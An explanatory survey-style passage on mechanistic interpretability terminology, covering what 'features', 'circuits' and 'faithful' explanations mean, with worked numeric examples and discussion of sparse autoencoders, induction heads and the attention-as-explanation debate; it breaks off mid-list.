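The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen". Theory also gives a reason to expect directions, because most of a network's computation consists of multiplying by weights and adding. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a feature with its own direction in a single step, while reading a feature stored nonlinearly would generally take several layers.

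Directions matter most in the residual stream, where individual entries have no special status. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. They often don't, perhaps because of superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that aren't quite at right angles.

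For "not good", suppose that a layer has just two dimensions, that its activation is (3, 4), and that the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for negated praise. The strength of the feature is the projection of the activation on that direction:

3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

The same calculation works for a direction that represents nothing. For instance, projecting onto (1, 0) gives 3. The result of 5 is therefore no evidence that the first direction is labeled correctly.

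Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that directions are the best way to represent all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. They think the success of probes and steering supports the weak version, and that there is substantial evidence against the strong one. However, Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, and that a nonlinear representation can be redescribed as a linear one with more exotic features. Unless researchers have an independent way to decide what the features are, they can use such redescriptions to explain away almost any counterexample to the strong version.

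### Two definitions from 2026

Four years later, researchers still disagreed about the definition. Joshi and colleagues write that "a feature is simply a subspace", meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. The subspace can be in the activations themselves or in a transformed version of them. A feature in this sense need not be meaningful or interpretable, and claiming that it is requires separate evidence.

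Barez and colleagues make that evidence part of the definition. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, and its activation must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. They use "concept" to mean a reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts. They say people need not have a word for it, so the definition covers the AlphaFold case, but a few paragraphs later they describe features as representations of human-interpretable concepts.

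Joshi and colleagues would count the direction (0.6, 0.8) as a feature without any experiment, and they would count a randomly chosen direction as one too. Barez and colleagues would first want evidence that the projection is high when a text negates praise and low when it doesn't, and that raising or lowering it changes the model's output in the expected way.

In practice both groups ask for the same kinds of tests, but they disagree about whether something can be a feature before it has passed them. The claim "We found a thousand features" is trivial under the geometric definition, since any space with at least two dimensions contains infinitely many lines, but under the causal definition it means that a thousand interventions succeeded. Unless authors state which definition they are using, readers have to guess how much testing took place.

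Joshi and colleagues also list what mechanistic interpretability researchers have called features in practice: single neurons, directions, the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders, and the nodes of circuits. They consider "dictionary element" the dominant meaning today.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the directions without such guidance. Researchers train its encoder and decoder together on a large collection of another model's activations. For example, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 units on the residual stream of GPT-2, which has 768 entries in the smallest version of the model.

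The encoder converts an activation *h* into a strength for each unit:

*z* = σ(*W*ₑ · *h* + *b*ₑ)

Each unit projects the activation onto its own direction (a row of *W*ₑ) and adds its own bias (an entry of *b*ₑ). In the simplest design, the function σ then sets negative results to zero. For "not good", a unit with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1 has a strength of 5 − 1 = 4. The negative bias sets a threshold, so the unit stays at zero when the projection is below 1.

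The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

*ĥ* = *W*_d · *z* + *b*_d

Each unit has a second direction in the decoder, a column of *W*_d. The decoder multiplies each of these directions by its unit's strength, then adds the results and a constant *b*_d. If our unit's second direction is also (0.6, 0.8), no other unit is active and the constant is zero, the result is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), somewhat shorter than the original (3, 4).

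Training adjusts both parts to make the loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · (sum of all strengths in *z*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Counting the active units would measure sparsity more directly, but it provides no gradient for training because the count stays the same when a strength changes slightly. Researchers usually also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

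The penalty also makes strengths too low, an effect called shrinkage. In our example, a strength of 4 gives a reconstruction error of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so with λ = 2 the loss is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A strength of 5 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss would be 0 + 2 × 5 = 10, so training favours the lower strength. Newer designs avoid this. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, commonly between 32 and 150, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each unit.

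After training, researchers collect the texts that activate a unit most strongly and describe what the texts have in common, often with the help of a language model. Our unit gets a label like "negated praise" only at this point.

Many authors call the units "latents", a general machine learning term for the hidden variables of an autoencoder. The word leaves open whether a unit means anything. If every unit is called a feature, then Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders found 16,384 features each by definition. Barez and colleagues' survey has this problem when it describes "dead features", units that never or almost never activate and can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned autoencoder. A unit that never activates can't predict a concept or influence its expression, so it isn't a feature by the survey's own definition. "Latent" has a drawback too, since in causal representation learning it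 refers to the hidden factors that generated the data, which is what mechanistic researchers avoid claiming when they use the word.

### Do two autoencoders find the same latents?

The activation (3, 4) is 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), but it is also 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). If (1, 0) stands for negation and (0, 1) for praise, "not good" could contain those two features or a single feature for negated praise, and we can't tell from the activation which description is right. Both allow a perfect reconstruction, but training penalises the total strength of the latents, so it favours a single latent with a strength of 5 over two with a total of 3 + 4 = 7. The model may still compute with negation and praise separately.

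According to Barez and colleagues, classical theory guarantees that this kind of method recovers the true directions if those directions are close enough to perpendicular. They think this condition is unlikely to hold in large language models, where many features are related. Researchers don't know the true directions, but they can train several autoencoders on the same activations and see whether they find the same ones.

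Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the weights at the start of training. Paulo and Belrose then paired up the latents to make the directions in each pair as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.)

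Only 42% of latents were shared, even with this fairly generous threshold. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the others. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared just 30% of them. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it.

Braun and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Their training runs were robust to the seed, even though the seed also changed which data the autoencoders saw. Paulo and Belrose note that this work used smaller autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, and their own experiments confirmed that this design is more stable than top-k. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible, but if agreement depends so much on the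 design of the autoencoder, that counts against the view that latents are the model's own units.

Latents without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to word fragments. The other run may have missed an interpretable feature. But a good description is weak evidence on its own, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce latents with plausible descriptions.

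Gerasimov and colleagues investigated what distinguishes the latents that recur across training runs. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured, for each latent in one of them, how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the others. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues' test doesn't use the encoder. Many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between.

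The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity, this harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents but only 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. The descriptions of stable latents were more often about phrases or broader meanings.

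Unstable latents don't seem to be pure noise, however. Together, they span fewer effective dimensions of activation space than stable latents do, and they occupy roughly the same region in every run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one autoencoder worked almost as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial activations from features they had chosen, some of which shared a low-dimensional region. The autoencoders recovered that region but not the individual features in it.

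Their explanation is that each run describes the same region with a different set of directions, as two maps of a town can use differently oriented grids. If so, the region is a reproducible feature in the sense of Joshi and colleagues, even though the latents that describe it are not. But the region has roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, so we learn little about what the model represents there from knowing that the region recurs.

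### Splitting, absorption and the missing atoms

Even latents that reappear in every run may not match the concepts in their descriptions. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, a single latent often splits into several more specific ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" latent that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. This split is an improvement, but sometimes splitting only produces latents that respond to one particular word in any context.

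Absorption is more misleading. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chanin and colleagues on latents that appear to detect words starting with a certain letter. A latent for "starts with S" may activate on most such words but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this for the same reason that it favours one latent for negated praise over separate latents for negation and praise: activating one latent that covers both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than activating two.

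Examples where the "starts with S" latent is active can't show which inputs starting with S fail to activate it. Chanin and colleagues find these inputs by training a probe for the same property and searching for cases where the probe detects it but the latent is inactive. Such cases matter for using latents as detectors, because when a latent labelled "deception" is inactive, the model may still represent deception through a more specific latent that has absorbed it.

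Splitting also raises the question of which autoencoder size is right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) examined whether autoencoders can provide canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace latents the smaller autoencoder already had, while others improved its performance when added, so they carried information it had missed.

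A larger autoencoder finds things that a smaller one misses, but its latents are not necessarily basic units. To test whether they are, Leask and colleagues trained "meta-SAEs", which are sparse autoencoders that take the decoder directions of another autoencoder as their data. Latents from large autoencoders often turned out to be combinations of latents from a smaller one. The pieces that a meta-SAE finds are not necessarily basic either, because it is itself a sparse autoencoder.

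These results count against defining a feature as something a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to, at least if autoencoders are a reasonable stand-in for that network. Larger autoencoders have not brought researchers closer to a fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for canonical units in some other way or choosing the autoencoder's size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise treat latents as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of the features a model actually uses.

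### Curved and multi-dimensional features

All these experiments still assume that a feature is a direction, which it may not be. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples, including a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 4 = 2. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the network solved the task with a Fourier transform, which converts numbers into waves. That amounts to placing the numbers around circles. Engels and colleagues argue that language models also have features that can't be reduced to single directions.

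To see why circles cause trouble, imagine that a model arranges the days of the week around one. Each day's position depends on two coordinates:

position of day *k* = (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

No single direction can represent this arrangement, because projecting the days onto any line flattens the circle and can put days from opposite sides next to each other. A sparse autoencoder can only use directions, so it would probably cover the circle with several latents, each active for a few neighbouring days. Different sets of latents, centred on different points of the circle, would reconstruct the activations about equally well.

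This could account for some of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders with different seeds may approximate nonlinear features in different ways, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues' argument that this should be expected whenever a concept has several dimensions. Joshi and colleagues can call the plane that contains the circle a feature, while Barez and colleagues can call the circle itself a feature if it passes their causal test. Someone who equates features with latents would have to count several features, and a larger autoencoder might well divide the same circle into more.

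## What is a "circuit", and what was it called before?

The word "circuit" already had different meanings in other fields before interpretability researchers used it. In electronics, a circuit is a set of components wired together, usually in a loop so that current can flow. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, a circuit is a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. It has no loops, and it computes an entire function from input to output. In neuroscience, a circuit is a group of connected nerve cells that perform a function together inside a much larger brain.

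In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. This meaning is closest to the one in neuroscience, where circuits are also not designed and researchers also have to decide where they end. Like a circuit in complexity theory, the subgraph has no loops. The electronic meaning is the most likely to mislead, because it suggests separate parts with fixed jobs that could easily be removed. Even within mechanistic interpretability, researchers have used the word for at least four different things.

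### Features joined by weights

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them. Each feature is a node, either a neuron or a direction, and an edge connects two nodes if they are in adjacent layers. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its input region and wheels at the bottom.

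Their most detailed example is the curve detector. It gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up in the right way. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. To test this account, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. The circuit still leaves out part of the network, because the real detector has many smaller weights whose role they acknowledged they didn't understand.

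### Two circuits inside one attention head

In a transformer, fixed weights between neurons are not enough to describe how information flows, because attention heads move different information on different inputs. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by splitting the weights of each head into two circuits. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies, and the query-key (QK) circuit determines the attention shares:

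*a*(*i*,*j*) = softmax over *j* of *x*(*i*) · *W*_QK · *x*(*j*)

In a single-layer model, multiplying each circuit by the embeddings gives a table with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. A "circuit" in this sense is a matrix inside a single head, and it doesn't have to correspond to any recognisable behaviour.

Splitting a head in this way can explain odd mistakes. Suppose one head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit connects "in" and "at" with the earlier "keep", while its OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit pairs "in" with "mind" or "at" with "bay", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

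### Induction heads on A B A B A

Elhage and colleagues found that models with two attention layers are more powerful because a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Their main example is the induction head, which can predict that B comes next after A B A B A.

A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token into the residual stream. The second B then carries two pieces of information, namely that it is a B and that it comes after an A. At the final A, the induction head looks for positions that come after an A:

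| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Written by the previous-token head | nothing useful | after A | after B | after A | after B |
| Matches what the induction head looks for at position 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Suppose the QK circuit gives a score of 4 to each match and 0 to anything else. Since *e*⁴ ≈ 54.6, the softmax gives each match 54.6 / (2 × 54.6 + 3) ≈ 0.49 of the attention. Both matching positions contain B, so B gets about 97% of the attention. The OV circuit then copies that token, which raises the logit of B.

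A one-layer model can copy earlier tokens too, but only where it has learned that they are likely to come next. Induction heads don't depend on that knowledge. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

Saphra and Wiegreffe regard this as an advance on earlier studies of individual attention heads because it explains how pairs of heads interact. Elhage and colleagues say they followed the lead of several earlier papers on attention heads. They think their work differs mainly in its goal, which was to explain the whole computation rather than describe attention patterns.

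However, "induction head" soon acquired a second definition. Elhage and colleagues had defined the heads mechanistically, as heads that copy by using the output of an earlier head. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, defined them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. Under this definition, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. This definition is much easier to check in a large model because it doesn't require knowing how the head finds the right position.

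Olsson and colleagues explicitly defined induction heads by their behaviour, but people often conflate that behaviour with the mechanism behind it. A head that passes the behavioural test may follow other rules on ordinary text, even in very small models. For example, one head in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation acts both as an induction head and as a rough previous-token head. So finding many heads that pass the test in a large model doesn't show that anyone understands how they work there.

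### Circuits for a task

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It shows how a three-step algorithm might remove the repeated name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before. Four induction heads add to the same signal by attending from the second "John" to "went", which two previous-token heads have marked as the word after the first "John". Here the induction heads help to detect a repetition, not to predict that "went" will come next.

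At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) read the signal from the second "John" and write information that makes later heads less likely to attend to that name. Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it towards the output.

The remaining ten heads fit the algorithm less neatly. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Eight backup name movers do little until researchers ablate the main name movers, then take over part of their work. The effect of removing a head can therefore understate how much it normally contributes.

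"Circuit" now means a set of components and the connections between them. Researchers usually test whether this subgraph can do the task without the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues call it a "capability circuit". Researchers define the capability with a dataset, such as sentences with two names, and average their measurements over the examples.

Wang and colleagues did much of the search by hand. ACDC, a later method by Conmy and colleagues, automates the search. It starts at the output and works backwards, applying activation patching to one connection at a time and removing the connection if the result changes by less than a chosen threshold.

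Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation:

estimated effect of a connection = gradient of the result × change in the activation

If an activation would change by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. EAP can score every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, whereas ACDC needs a separate run for each connection it tests. But EAP's estimate can be wrong when the effect is nonlinear or several connections interact. With either method, researchers choose how many connections to keep, so the size of a circuit is partly their decision.

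### Circuits for a single prompt

*Query Circuits* (2025) distinguishes capability circuits from circuits that explain how a model responds to a single prompt. The best-known kind of single-prompt circuit is the attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Its internal nodes are mainly latents rather than whole attention heads or MLPs.

Ameisen and colleagues get these latents by training a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder replaces the model's MLPs, while the original attention heads remain.

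For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then calculate how much each active latent contributes directly to each later one:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × how strongly *t* reads what *s* writes

The second factor includes the effect of the attention heads that carry information between positions. If *s* has an activity of 3 and the factor is 0.5, *s* contributes 1.5 to *t*. On another prompt the activity may be zero, and then the edge disappears. The graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it and group similar latents. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the finished graph might lead from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

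The labels make these graphs easier to understand than a diagram of attention heads, but the graphs describe a replacement model that only approximates the original MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns fixed when they calculate the edges, so the graph can show that a head carried information from one position to another, but not why the head attended where it did. On A B A B A, the graph would leave out how the induction head finds the right position, which is the most interesting step.

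| Use of "circuit" | Nodes | Edges | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Neurons or directions | Weights | The network on any input |
| QK and OV circuits | Tokens, once multiplied out | Entries in a matrix | One head on any input |
| Wang and colleagues | Mainly attention heads | Effects measured by intervention | A set of examples of one task |
| Attribution graph | Mainly transcoder latents | Direct contributions | A single prompt |

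### What earlier researchers had already found

Researchers were extracting algorithms from networks long before any of these uses. In 1992, Giles and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to decide whether strings of zeros and ones follow certain rules. A standard example is the rule that a string must not contain three zeros in a row. They divided each neuron's range into a few intervals, which split the space of possible activations into cells. They then obtained a finite automaton by feeding in strings and recording which cell followed which. For the rule about zeros, an automaton needs only four states: the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, or it has already broken the rule.

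Unlike most later circuits, the automaton is a complete algorithm from input to output, and anyone can test it on new strings. But each of its states corresponds to a region in the activation space of the whole network, so it doesn't show which neurons carry out which step. Giles and colleagues also didn't test it by intervening on individual components. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between this work and recent circuit discovery, but they treat the automaton as an alternative to a circuit, not an early version of one.

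In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues came closer to the later meaning. They studied how an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, predicts the right verb form in sentences like "The boy near the cars greets". The model has to store the fact that "boy" is singular while it processes the plural "cars". When they ablated the model's 1,300 units one at a time, they found that two units, one for singular and one for plural, were mainly responsible for storing number over long distances. They also found units that tracked the structure of the sentence and partly controlled the two number units.

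This work already included a specific behaviour, components with distinct roles, causal evidence and some of the connections, so the usual description of earlier NLP work as the study of isolated neurons is not quite fair. However, Lakretz and colleagues did not test whether the units they had found could do the task with the rest of the network switched off.

Voita and colleagues ran something closer to such a test in the same year, on a transformer that translates English into Russian. They gave each attention head a gate that training could close, and added a penalty for every open gate. They could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the English sentence, and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The surviving heads often had recognisable roles, such as attending to neighbouring words, following grammatical relations or picking out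 rare words.

They had therefore shown that a small set of specialised heads can be enough. But they studied translation as a whole rather than one narrow behaviour, and they did not work out an algorithm that the heads carry out together. Their model also kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could adapt, whereas Wang and colleagues left the weights of GPT-2 small unchanged.

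Other NLP researchers used learned masks to search for parts of a network without changing its weights. Cao and colleagues (2021) looked for a subnetwork of BERT that could perform a linguistic task, such as labelling parts of speech. They called this a probe, and it was better than an ordinary probe at distinguishing what BERT had learned from what the probe itself could learn. Like later circuit work, the method automated the search, but the researchers chose the task, and BERT may not perform it when it predicts words.

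De Cao and colleagues (2022) applied masks to the language model's own predictions. In LSTMs, they found small sets of neurons that affect number agreement or gender bias when their activations are changed. These neurons had no other obvious role. Their method provides the causal link to behaviour that Cao and colleagues' method lacks, but a set of neurons has no edges and doesn't show the order of computation.

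The charge of rediscovery is only partly right. NLP researchers had found most of the elements of a circuit by 2022, which someone who read only the later papers could easily miss. But none of these earlier studies combined named roles, the connections between them and a test of the whole subgraph as Wang and colleagues did. Some of the later work also builds directly on the earlier methods. For example, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with the subnetwork probe, and Barez and colleagues placed that probe in the same line of research as newer methods that learn which connections to remove.

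### Can one behaviour have several circuits?

A network may have more than one circuit for a task, though people often write about "the" circuit. Omlin and Giles already had reason to suspect this in 1996, when they extracted several different automata from the same recurrent network, all consistent with its training data, and had to propose a rule for choosing between them.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Both algorithms always give the same answers, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses.

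Even when they looked inside the networks, Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different places. These are toy networks, but larger ones have more redundancy and seem unlikely to be less ambiguous. The results are hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network contains a unique explanation of its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

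Two circuits with different connections may still be the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recommends testing each circuit under every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ. It also shows that the result depends on which connections the test leaves on. If a head sends information to ten later components but the circuit includes only one of those connections, some tests still keep all ten. This can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hide differences between circuits. However, in six models where direct ablations had shown that two rules relied on different components, the circuits did differ in both structure and function.

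The choice of examples also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits that EAP had found on one version of indirect object identification in GPT-2 and tested them on other versions. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Scores near 1 usually mean a circuit recovers most of the behaviour, so this one hardly worked even on the sentences it came from. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses a different mechanism for three people, and better evidence that a circuit from an automated method can fail on a task researchers consider well understood.

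Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size. For example, destroying 90% of a behaviour by ablating 26 chosen heads would be much less impressive if ablating 26 random heads destroyed 80%.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed formal statistical tests for three common claims: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in it, and that it contains no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Those deliberately built into models did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests can show that a circuit is incomplete or larger than necessary, but more than one circuit may pass them all.

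## What does it mean for an explanation to be "faithful"?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually call a circuit "faithful" if it reproduces the model's behaviour when they switch off the rest of the network. The term is much older than research on circuits. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. They also list other names for roughly the same idea, including "fidelity", "transparency" and "descriptive accuracy".

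Most researchers would agree that a faithful explanation accurately reflects what the model does. But nobody can check that directly, so they measure a proxy. The proxy depends on whether the explanation is a simpler model, a ranking of words, a circuit or a paragraph the model wrote about its own reasoning.

### Fidelity and deletion in explainable AI

To explain a prediction of a network *f*, LIME picks the simple model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

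*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

*L* measures how badly *g* matches the network's outputs on variations of the input, and π gives more weight to variations close to the original. Ω measures how complex *g* is, for example by counting the non-zero weights of a linear model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, calls a good match near the input "local fidelity".

Reducing one term can increase the other. In the "not good" example, the best linear fit was off by 1 on each of the four texts, so its squared errors add up to 4, and it has one non-zero weight apart from a constant. Adding a feature for the word pair reduces the error to 0 but requires two non-zero weights. If the penalty is 5 per weight, the worse fit has the lower total, 4 + 5 = 9 compared with 0 + 10 = 10.

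Fidelity only measures how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's. Suppose a bank's neural network uses income to decide who gets a loan. A decision tree that uses postcodes instead could agree with the network on 98% of customers and so have excellent fidelity, but it would mislead someone who relied on it to explain a rejected loan.

Saliency maps and other input attributions don't make predictions that researchers could compare with the network's, so researchers use deletion tests instead. *A matter of attitude* (2023) describes the usual version, in which researchers remove pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and recompute the probability of the correct answer as they go. A steep fall means the map found pixels the model needed.

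One can't delete a pixel, only give it another colour. In the experiments in *A matter of attitude*, maps built from positive gradients beat the standard saliency map when black replaced the deleted pixels, and maps built from negative gradients beat it when white did. This makes sense, since a positive gradient marks pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter. The choice of colour can therefore decide which map looks more faithful.

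As with deleted words, the output may change partly because the input is odd. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Remove And Retrain (ROAR) to avoid this problem. Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no drop for three attribution methods until 70% of the pixels were removed.

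Retraining creates a different problem, because the new model is not the one that needed explaining. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR finds the variables that matter for accuracy rather than for a specific prediction. If two variables carry the same information, the original model may have used only one, but a retrained model can use the other, so accuracy need not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurry maps also get better scores than they should.

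### Faithful or merely convincing

In NLP, Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to stop confusing plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. A system trained on human-written explanations will probably produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. When a judge is considering a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

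They also imagine a system to show why helping users isn't evidence of faithfulness. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests. People who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human answers doesn't work either, because a faithful explanation of a model's mistake should look wrong.

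They found that existing tests rely on one or more of these assumptions, which they don't necessarily endorse:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that they contribute independently.

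All of these assumptions have simple counterexamples. The phrase "not good" violates the linearity assumption because the effect of "good" depends on "not". Two networks that compute XOR with different algorithms violate the model assumption. If that assumption were true, there would be little need for mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers had mostly used such assumptions to show that a method is *not* faithful, which takes only one counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model and so is bound to be wrong somewhere. They wanted measures of whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

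### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about faithfulness in NLP began with models that are now old-fashioned. A recurrent network processed the text, then a single attention layer set the weight of each word's activation in the answer. It was tempting to plot these weights as a heat map and call it an explanation.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention shares agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leaving words out. On posts about baseball and hockey, its τ with gradients was only around 0.1. When they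 replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network mixes words, so the activation at "waste" already contains information about its neighbours.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention shares while keeping everything else in the model fixed. For one negative review, the model had put a lot of attention on "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found another set of shares that concentrated on "was" and gave almost the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original shares changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Across many texts and tasks, they found very different shares that changed the output by no more than 0.01. An exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records determine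 the classification.

"Attention is not Explanation" argues that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. If the model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, the heat map doesn't explain that answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the altered attention. Jain and Wallace had chosen new shares separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review in this dataset has 179 tokens on average, and the model turns them into one number, so there are bound to be many ways to get the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments of their own:

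- They forced the model to attend equally to all words. On news articles, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only went from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly doing anything there and the news data couldn't settle the question. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which made the altered attention look less remarkable.
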